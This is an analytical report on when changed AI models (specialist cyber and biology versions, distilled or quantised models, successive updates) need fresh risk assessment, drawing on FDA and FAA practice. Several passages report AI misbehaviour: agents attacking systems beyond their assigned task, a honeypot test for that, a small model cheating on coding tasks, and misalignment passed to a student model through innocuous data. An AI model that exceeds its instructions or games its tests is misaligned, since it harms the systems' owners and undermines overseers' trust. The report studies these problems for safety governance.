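A capability rating can reveal little about a change to a model, as OpenAI's cybersecurity versions show. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it answered 95% of requests tied to advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for Sol. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that the previous specialist version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had answered 57.3%. Although Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were very different products for a would-be attacker, OpenAI rated both as High because it rates models without counting their safeguards.

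OpenAI had trained the new version for exploit development, and it beat Sol on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The Next Web noted that it did worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports. At launch, OpenAI had published the new version's rating but not its system card, which was to follow. The missing card was a bigger gap than it would have been for a minor update, because the model's refusals had almost disappeared.

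### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, 2026, this time with a system card, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the same rating as Astra. Critical is the highest level, so readers have to look at the tests to see what the training added.

These tests gave different results for the size of the gain. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside tester, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges.

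Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase includes both the improvement from Sol to Astra and whatever the specialist training added, so it can't settle the disagreement about GPT-6 Cyber and Astra.

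After its agents attacked systems outside their assigned task during the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a new behaviour test, ExploitGym Honeypot. The test gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when the instructions were included.

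This is the right kind of test for a specialist version, because vetting users doesn't protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. The July agents, for example, were working inside OpenAI. But the comparison Riley reports is with the previous specialist model, so it doesn't show whether the new training made GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra at staying within its instructions or whether Astra was already as good.

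OpenAI relies largely on limiting access to guard against malicious users. The first customers were a select group within Daybreak Red, the part of its programme that covers offensive-style work such as penetration testing. API requests must come from approved networks by default. The conditions for the August models included identity checks, extra account security, continuous monitoring and legally binding agreements. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks, which would weaken a safety case that relies on the group of users being small.

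Other developers do something similar without making a new model. According to Shao, Google offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. As with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only the capability results still apply to the version without guardrails.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, June 2026). Unlike GPT-5.5, the model doesn't refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models.

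OpenAI repeated its biology tests and published the scores alongside those of the parent model and GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times as much compute.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
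| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Identifying proteins that bind to a target | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

The largest gain was on the unpublished protocols, which depend on hands-on knowledge that is hard to find online. The new model scored 9.2 percentage points higher on that test, or about 14 more correct answers out of 156. On protein binding and DNA design, it was far below the levels at which OpenAI would become concerned, which are 50% and 80% respectively. By OpenAI's figures, the model scored less than one point below GPT-5.5 on both published protocols and DNA design, although OpenAI states that it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology.

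The company kept the High rating in biology and concluded that the model was below Critical. It found the model's cybersecurity ability to be no greater than GPT-5.5's, but published no scores. It carried over the rating for AI self-improvement because the additional data was unrelated to that subject. This is a reasonable argument about ability, since training on biology is unlikely to teach a model to automate AI research.

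The argument is weaker for behaviour. OpenAI omitted results outside biology partly because the model had received the same safety training as GPT-5.5. Qi and colleagues found that harmless extra training could weaken a model's refusals, so the same safety training doesn't guarantee the same result. OpenAI also trained the model to keep refusing requests that would meaningfully enable biological weapons, but the card has no measurement of how reliably it does so. Without real-time blocking, nothing else stops a harmful answer from reaching an approved user if the model fails to refuse.

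OpenAI therefore limited access to the model instead of limiting its abilities or applying some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI reviews each applicant's purpose, governance and security, and customers must restrict the model to authorised staff. This could well work for a few large institutions. In October, OpenAI announced a plan for eligible academic laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. A university laboratory with visiting students may find it harder than a drug company to control who uses an account.

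Two weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). It has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which the June card covered in a few sentences. It keeps four of the six biology tests and replaces the protein-binding and DNA tests with four others, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

### Who assesses a customer's version

Nobody has a clear duty to do a full severe-risk assessment of most versions that customers make. OpenAI's framework treats enabling fine-tuning as a possible change in deployment conditions, which suggests one assessment when the service opens rather than one for each customer's version. Under the EU's one-third test, a customer almost never does enough training to become responsible for the model itself.

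Providers do run some checks. Microsoft's documentation for fine-tuning OpenAI's models on Azure says that the training data is automatically screened and the finished version is tested before the customer can deploy it. The process stops if either check finds too much harmful content, in categories that include violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. A version that had become better at finding software flaws could still pass easily.

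Contracts leave much of the rest to the customer. OpenAI's business terms make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that developers may have to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A customer can test whether a fine-tuned model gives good insurance advice but, like Cohere's customers, is seldom equipped to test for severe risks.

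Before opening the service, the provider should test how dangerous a determined customer could make the model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It can then rely on quick automated checks of individual versions, provided they cover refusals and behaviour outside the customer's subject. The customer should test the version in its own product and tell the provider if the purpose changes.

OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 come closest to this. The company tries to monitor for material changes in a customer's approved use, deployment of the model or user base. It can then ask for more information, or narrow or revoke access. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss on their own computer has nobody to notify, and any assessment is up to them.

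## Smaller versions distilled from an assessed model

A large model's test results can help rule out dangerous abilities in a smaller version, but only at thresholds the large model hasn't reached. They don't reliably predict whether the smaller version will refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore run separate tests on many of their small models, though OpenAI has reused some results from larger models for its highest threshold.

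### How a model gets smaller

In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, answers a set of prompts, and the developer usually discards the poor answers. The developer then trains a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce the rest, and normally gives the student safety training afterwards.

A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose the teacher expects the next word to be "contaminated" with a probability of 70%, "dead" with 25% and "healthy" with 5%. The student learns more from these three figures than from the single word "contaminated". Training reduces the quantity

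−Σ p(t) log q(t)

where p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t and q(t) is the student's. The sum covers all possible tokens and is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Quantisation keeps the same model but rounds its weights. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are available. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4, so the 4-bit version can run on much cheaper hardware.

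### The upper-limit argument

The usual reason for skipping a new assessment is that the smaller model is no stronger than one the company has already assessed, so the parent model's result is an upper limit. OpenAI used similar reasoning to defend releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, as does footnote 6 of its framework.

The argument is strong for quantisation, because rounding a model's weights adds no knowledge. It is weaker for distillation, which produces new weights, often using other training data.

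The case for treating the larger model as an upper limit is weaker still if the smaller model wasn't distilled from it. Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Haiku 4.5, its small October 2025 model, mentions internally generated data but doesn't name a teacher model. Neither does OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 family. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such models were distilled from larger ones, so the upper limit has to be based on a comparison of test results.

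### Weaker overall, but not on every test

Haiku 4.5 shows how uneven a small model's abilities can be. In its system card, Anthropic compares it with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from May 2025. Higher scores mean more capability.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Questions about scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.32 | 0.36 |
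| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Professional hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku did much better than Sonnet 4 on one long virology task and much worse on the other. Both tasks include designing genetic sequences, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku wasn't reliably good at sequence design. On one part of a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, Haiku scored 0.5, ahead of the 0.42 scored by Sonnet 4.5, a larger model with stricter safeguards. Haiku still didn't pass that part reliably.

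In July 2026, OpenAI found a clearer ranking among its GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship at the time; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored highest on three of the four tests for the High level in biology. Terra led the fourth with 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That test has only 60 questions and may be too easy to show differences between the models, so Terra's lead could be noise. In hacking challenges, Sol scored highest, followed by Terra and then Luna.

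The upper limit therefore seems to hold fairly well for general ability but can fail on a particular task.

### Refusals and other safeguards

A smaller model trained on an assessed model's answers may learn that model's refusals, but only if the training prompts include requests the assessed model refuses. Later training can weaken these refusals, as it can in any fine-tuned model.

The small models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse about as reliably as the large ones on most tests. Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.4% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 99.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% for Claude Opus 4.1. The exceptions mostly involved subjects such as biological weapons, where Haiku occasionally gave high-level information, apparently because it assumed an academic purpose. Anthropic judged that one such answer, about making the smallpox virus, was not nearly detailed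 enough to cause harm.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were similar for most kinds of harmful content. The table includes two tests on which the smaller models did worse. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding help with violent crime | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Avoiding prohibited gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Not overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

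A less capable model can thus be more dangerous to its own user because it makes more mistakes. Results on other kinds of behaviour are mixed. Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's announcement, which CMSWire reproduces. But on coding tasks that give a model an incentive to cheat, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, did not advance the company's capability frontier but posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though the risk was still very low.

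The protections around the model can differ too. OpenAI adapted its safeguards to each GPT-5.6 model, and in its summary it lists only Sol and Terra as having new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it answers. When Sol's safeguards block a prompt, OpenAI lets users retry it on a less capable model. This helps people whose requests were harmless, but it also gives attackers a second chance, so the smaller model's safeguards need their own tests.

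### Many cheap attempts

A lower price lets an attacker make more attempts with the same money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Sol costs $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship released with it in November 2026, costs $40, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

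Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time with the larger model and 10% with the smaller one, and each attempt uses the same number of tokens. For the price of one attempt with the larger model, an attacker can make four with the smaller one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

The weaker model can be slightly more useful to an attacker because it allows more attempts, but only if the attacker can recognise success and tolerate the failures. A hacker usually knows when an exploit has worked, but someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before discovering the mistake. More attempts also don't help with a task the model can't do at all.

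Real differences in ability can be much smaller than in this example. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Developers should therefore compare models at equal cost as well as at equal token counts. OpenAI made this easier with GPT-5.6 by publishing curves of score against model effort.

### When the parent is over the threshold

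The upper-limit argument works only if the parent is below the threshold. If the parent is above it, the smaller model could be on either side. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High but not Critical in biology and cybersecurity, so its results could help rule out Critical, but not High, for the smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested both and rated them High in both areas. They were the first smaller models in any OpenAI model family to reach High in any area.

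OpenAI applied Sol's result for the Critical level in cybersecurity to Terra and Luna, arguing that they were smaller and did worse on tests such as the hacking challenges. Sol had worked for days on widely used, well-protected software without producing a complete exploit of critical severity. It was limited mainly by its judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into an exploit, rather than by the breadth of its search. Luna's lower price would let an attacker run many copies, but this would mainly broaden the search, so it is unlikely to overturn OpenAI's conclusion.

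The biology case is less well documented. OpenAI concluded that none of the three new models had reached Critical, but it published scores on the three relevant tests only for Sol. Sol's scores were all below OpenAI's warning levels. Terra's and Luna's probably were too, but a sentence explaining that inference would have been useful, especially as Terra had scored highest on another biology test.

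By November, the argument could not be used for cybersecurity, because GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra reached High in AI self-improvement but Sol did not. Giving Sol the same self-improvement rating as Astra would have been cautious but wrong.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

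Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another team found it in a version of Gemma 3. Cloud and colleagues also trained a student on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, and the student became misaligned. A developer that screens training data for harmful text would miss this, because the numbers look harmless.

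Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass from teacher to student unless the two had the same base model, or nearly the same one. Their explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, pulls its weights towards the other's. Training on the same numbers doesn't have this effect when the starting weights differ.

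A small model usually has a different base from its large teacher, so this hidden route is probably a minor concern for ordinary distillation. It matters more when a developer uses one version of a model to produce training data for the next version. Ordinary distillation can still pass on traits more directly. For example, if a teacher flatters users in its answers, the student will probably learn to flatter them too.

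*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, developers that train all of a student's weights have less to worry about. But the researchers used open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not apply to the GPT results. Until this is settled, developers should at least test a student for any known fault of its teacher.

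An outsider can also distill a model without the developer's consent, by collecting its answers through the API and training another model on them. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. A model distilled this way would lack OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't assess it if it didn't know the model existed.

### What developers tested and what they carried over

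Anthropic had released two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, under AI Safety Level 3, so it couldn't use them to justify weaker safeguards for Haiku 4.5. It therefore tested whether Haiku needed Level 3 too. It ran only automated tests, including on versions trained to be helpful without refusing, and reported results from the version that scored highest on most tests. Haiku stayed below the thresholds, and Anthropic released it under Level 2.

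This was a reasonable partial assessment. Anthropic skipped expert attacks on the model and trials with human participants. It also left out the government testing it had arranged for earlier models, because it didn't consider Haiku a frontier model.

| Small model | What the developer tested | What it carried over or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biology, autonomy and some cybersecurity, with automated tests | Human trials and government testing |
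| OpenAI's o4-mini | Hacking challenges, alongside o3 | No carried-over rating known |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | High level in biology and cybersecurity | Sol's result below Critical in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Luna | High level in biology | Separate biology tests for Critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | General capability compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pro's result below the critical levels |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Cybersecurity, with its own rating in each tracked area | SecureBio's outside biology assessment covered Astra |

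Outside testers tend to concentrate on flagship models. SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute all tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reported no equivalent tests of Terra or Luna. For GPT-6.2, SecureBio assessed variants of Astra and found the early weakness in its refusals. OpenAI found that both Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted what they refuse. An outside test of GPT-6.2 Sol would have been a useful check on that adjustment.

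Google's Flash models show that a small model isn't always less sensitive than a larger one, and that intended use is a better guide to sensitivity than size. Google relied on Pro's assessment results for Flash Live, a voice model. But it offers Flash Cyber, which is meant for security work, only to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### Which parent to compare with

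Small models can overtake older flagships within months. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its family, beat GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's hacking challenges four months after GPT-5.4's release. In November 2025, OpenAI had not rated any model as High in cybersecurity, but a year later it rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. A developer that assumed Sol was no more capable than the previous year's flagship would have rated it two levels too low.

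The version number also doesn't always identify the right parent. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Terra had no released flagship of its own generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents Terra, with separate sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. If GPT-6 Astra was stronger than Terra in every risk area, it was a sensible reference for Terra's capabilities, whichever model supplied Terra's training data.

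For each risk area, the developer should set an upper limit on the new model's capabilities by choosing an assessed model that is below the threshold and clearly stronger than the new one on current tests. This could be the teacher, a larger sibling or an older flagship, and it may be a different model for each area, much as the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test compares models risk by risk. If no such model exists, the developer has to test the small model's capabilities directly. The developer should always test the small model's safeguards and behaviour and compare them with those of the model customers are using now.

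## Deciding a case and checking the decision

Choosing the right model to compare with is the first step in deciding any case, whether the developer has distilled a model, updated it or given it a browser. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the baseline version for each risk. This is the last version that had a full assessment of that risk, with whatever tools and computing time the testers gave it.
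2. List every change since then, including those that seemed too small to matter. The list should cover training, tools, system prompts, computing time, safeguards and access.
3. Find the clause that applies, in the developer's framework and in any relevant law.
4. Estimate the effect on the model's abilities. Run the same tests on the baseline and the new version, and give the new version at least the tools and computing time that customers will have.
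5. Check separately whether the safeguards still work.
6. Choose no action, a partial check or a full assessment.
7. Record the reasons and who made the decision.

The fifth step is easier if the developer has decided in advance how good its safeguards must be at each level of the model's ability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting thresholds in pairs. One threshold is for a key risk indicator, which is a measure of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test. The other is for a key control indicator, which is a measure of protection, such as how many conversations a month get past the safeguards. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

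In the sixth step, the developer can reasonably take no action if the change can't plausibly affect abilities or safeguards, or if the original tests already covered it. A partial check is suitable if the change could affect a few results that the developer can name. The developer should do a full assessment when the total gain since the baseline, plus a margin for error, reaches the level at which it had planned to act, or when its reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

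Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register that names one person as the owner of each risk. They also recommend that the executive who runs the risk management process not be one of the managers who make the risk decisions. For a product launch, this means the manager who wants to ship shouldn't decide alone that a change is immaterial.

### Five small updates and a browser

All the numbers in this example are invented. On January 1, a company does a full assessment of whether a model could help people with biological weapons. The model scores 60 out of 100 on the main biology test, and the company sets an alert level of 75. If the score reaches that level, the company will do another full assessment. It then releases an update on the first of each month from February to June, and each update adds 3 points to the score. On July 1, it gives the model a web browser, which adds 4 points.

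| Date | Change | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over January version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Full assessment | 60 | – | – |
| February 1 | Update 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| March 1 | Update 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| April 1 | Update 3 | 69 | 3 | 9 |
| May 1 | Update 4 | 72 | 3 | 12 |
| June 1 | Update 5 | 75 | 3 | 15 |
| July 1 | Browser | 79 | 4 | 19 |

Suppose the company treats any gain below 5 points as immaterial. If it compares each version with the previous one, it will never do another assessment, even after the model passes the alert level. If it compares each version with January's, it can see that by the fifth update the combined gains have used up the 15-point margin.

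The January test conditions also affect when the warning comes. If the testers had given the model a browser in January, and it had added the same 4 points, the first score would have been 64. The model would then have reached 76 with the fourth update, and the company would have had its warning a month earlier.

### How test error changes the decision

A model's score varies between runs even when nothing has changed. Suppose a single run has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard error of

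√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

A gain of 3 points is only about one standard error, so the company can't distinguish any single update from chance. If it waits for a statistically significant gain over the previous version, it will dismiss every update, including the browser, even though the total gain of 15 points is more than five standard errors.

Error also matters near the alert level. If the model's true score is exactly 75, a single run is as likely to score below 75 as above it. A cautious company would act when the score plus two standard errors reaches the alert level. If two standard errors are 4 points, it would act at 71 and do the full assessment at the fourth update.

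The company could narrow the margin by averaging four runs, which would halve the standard error to 1 point. The fourth update's upper estimate would then be 72 + 2 = 74, just below the alert level, and the full assessment could wait for the fifth update. The company can choose between paying for more runs and assessing the model a month earlier. But it must set the number of runs beforehand, or it could keep rerunning the test until it gets a convenient score.

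Extra runs don't fix a test with too few questions. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

as an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. This error partly cancels out when two versions answer the same questions, but it remains when the company uses the score to judge whether the model is dangerous.

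The safeguards need their own comparison. Suppose they block 96% of dangerous biology requests in June but only 85% in July, because some instructions now arrive through web pages. The share that gets through has nearly quadrupled, from 4% to 15%. In January, this decline would have mattered less for severe risks, because the company was relying mainly on the model's limited ability. By July, the model has passed the alert level, and the company may have to rely on its safeguards.

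In this case, the company should do a partial check in May, with four runs of the biology test and a few practical tasks. It should then do a full biology assessment before releasing the June update. Since it already plans to add the browser in July, it should include the browser in the June assessment instead of doing two assessments in a row.

The record for June could be short. It would include the January baseline, the five updates, the planned browser, and the 15-point gain with its margin of error. It would also name the clause, the person who decided and anyone who disagreed, and list developments that would reopen the decision, such as connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

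### The same case under three frameworks

When the three largest developers' frameworks would call for a new assessment depends on how strictly one reads them. The table assumes that the January model was below every threshold and that the developer released all the updates publicly.

| Developer | Baseline for an update | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Update 4 or earlier | Browser launch |
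| Google DeepMind | Last version with a full assessment | Update 4 | Update 5, or later if it runs no biology test |
| Anthropic | All models with a published risk analysis | Update 5 or earlier | Regular Risk Report, due by July 1 |

The alert level of 75 resembles the indicative thresholds that OpenAI sets for its automated tests. Under the strict reading, the general rule in OpenAI's framework applies as soon as an update has a plausible chance of reaching High, and a score of 72 surely meets that standard. Under the lenient reading, the company looks only at the example about incremental updates. Gains of 3 points a month are neither unexpected nor individually significant, so the company does no new assessment until the browser counts as a significant new feature.

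Footnote 6 supports the stricter reading, because its exemption depends on OpenAI having "previously determined" that the original model was below High. If OpenAI made no such determination for the first four updates, the comparison should go back to January, and the gain is 15 points. Even then, a score of 75 doesn't determine the rating, because the Safety Advisory Group can consider other evidence.

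The fifth update meets both of Google DeepMind's conditions, because the gain since January is large and removes the margin that Google relied on when it accepted the risk. But Google might not see this gain if it skips the optional biology test. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it finds the model is still far from that level, it may raise the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but Google should publish its reasons, because a threshold that rises with the model's capabilities gives no protection.

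The browser alone would trigger nothing, and the June assessment would cover it only if the testers had anticipated a browsing product.

Under section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the answer depends on what Anthropic has published. If Anthropic published an analysis of biological risks with each update, the baseline would rise every month, and a gain of 3 points would probably never be enough. If it had published nothing since January, the fifth update would be 15 points ahead of the last analysed version and could well qualify. Publishing more makes the off-cycle trigger less likely to apply, although the published analyses might contain the same warning.

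Anthropic's regular Risk Reports give it a second chance to assess these changes. If its last report came out on January 1, the next is due by July 1 and can describe its models as they stood on June 1. That report would cover the fifth update but could leave out the browser, which might then not be covered until the following report, as late as January.

### What outsiders can check

A journalist or customer who suspects the company missed a trigger could find some of the evidence in public documents. The system card should give the January score, the release notes should list the updates and the browser, and the framework should contain the clause. Outsiders can also run their own biology tests on the old and new versions if the January snapshot is still available.

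Such tests could reveal a large gain, but they couldn't prove that the model had reached 75. Outsiders get the version with safeguards, so a 15-point rise in its score might reflect greater knowledge or only fewer refusals. Testers can reduce this problem by using harmless questions that require similar skills, but the result is then less directly relevant.

Several other facts would probably remain hidden:

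- the scores of updates released without a system card
- the alert level, if the developer hasn't published it
- the forecast that would make a gain "unexpected" under OpenAI's framework
- the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards
- any decision that an update was too small to assess.

When a developer publishes nothing about an update, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the update and found it immaterial or never considered it.

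Deadlines are much easier to check, since anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report within six months of the last one. Anthropic's first Risk Report also lists all Claude models by release date, which helps readers check whether the report left any out. The company discloses the existence of each redaction in the public version and usually tries to explain it briefly.

Outsiders can also check changes to the rules, because Anthropic describes updates to its policy on a public page. In April 2026, it clarified two passages, including the definition of its threshold for automated AI research, after readers pointed out unclear wording. If a trigger has been removed, readers can at least find out when it was removed.

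Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so they can see more than the public can. It also lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it may choose whether to tell the public.

OpenAI has started to let outside organisations work in a secure environment on its premises, where they evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The protocols for their work cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

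This arrangement could cover much of what outsiders can't see, if the assessors also examine decisions not to test. For instance, they could randomly pick ten changes that OpenAI had judged immaterial, read the reasons and rerun the relevant tests. Assessors who reviewed only the models that OpenAI chose to assess would miss the company's most likely mistake, failing to notice that an assessment was due.

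### Medical devices and planned changes

Makers of medical devices in the United States have long faced a similar problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a filing called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the manufacturer later changes the device in a way that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, it must file again.

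The FDA's choice of baseline would prevent the mistake in the invented example. In slides for manufacturers, the FDA recommends comparing a modified device with the device "as most recently cleared" and assessing simultaneous changes separately and together. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) noted that a draft of the guidance called for manufacturers to make a comparison at every change and to review the cumulative impact of all changes since the last clearance. An AI developer that followed this approach would compare the fifth update with the January model and find a gain of 15 points.

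According to the National Law Review, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) doesn't require a manufacturer to file again for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, but the manufacturer must document its reasons for not filing. It does have to file if the change introduces a new risk of significant harm that the most recently cleared device doesn't effectively mitigate. This is sensible because the manufacturer can deal quickly with a harmless change and still leave a record for an inspector.

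When a manufacturer files again, it should describe the earlier changes that didn't require a filing, according to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*, an article in a trade magazine. AI developers could easily do the same by listing in each system card every change since the last full assessment, with a short reason for each decision not to test. Readers could then reconstruct a series of small updates, though only after the next card came out.

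The FDA also lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. A plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

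An AI developer could write a similar plan when it first assesses a model. The company in the example might list a browser and a larger computing budget as planned changes, and name the biology and prompt-injection tests it would run before each launch. It could proceed if the biology score stayed below 71 and the safeguards blocked at least 95% of dangerous requests, and would do a full assessment otherwise. The product team would know the conditions months before launch, and the company would find it harder to relax them under pressure.

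Advance plans are harder to apply to general-purpose models than to medical devices. A manufacturer can test whether a changed device still does its stated job, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and even narrow training can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Advance plans are therefore better suited to new tools and computing budgets than to new training. Also, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas under the voluntary frameworks the developer would approve its own. Publishing the plan would partly make up for the lack of outside review.

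### Changed aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation rules also distinguish between small and large changes. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate for each aircraft design. The manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if it changes a certified design so extensively that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. For smaller changes, it can amend the old one. With some exceptions, a change the FAA considers significant must meet the latest safety standards in the areas it affects.

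One of the FAA's tests for a significant change is whether the assumptions behind the original certification still hold. AI developers could use the same test when they add a tool. If a company accepted a chatbot's risks because the chatbot couldn't act without a person, adding a tool that lets it send email by itself breaks that assumption, regardless of its score on a biology test. The FAA also considers a change together with earlier relevant changes. Like the FDA, it doesn't let a manufacturer treat each change in isolation.

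These rules did not prevent the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing certified it by amending a certificate from the 1960s. The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Early in development, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at lower speeds.

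The FAA did not fully assess the stronger version of MCAS before it certified the aircraft in 2017. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation authorities later criticised the certification process for inadequate review of how the changes worked together and how pilots would respond.

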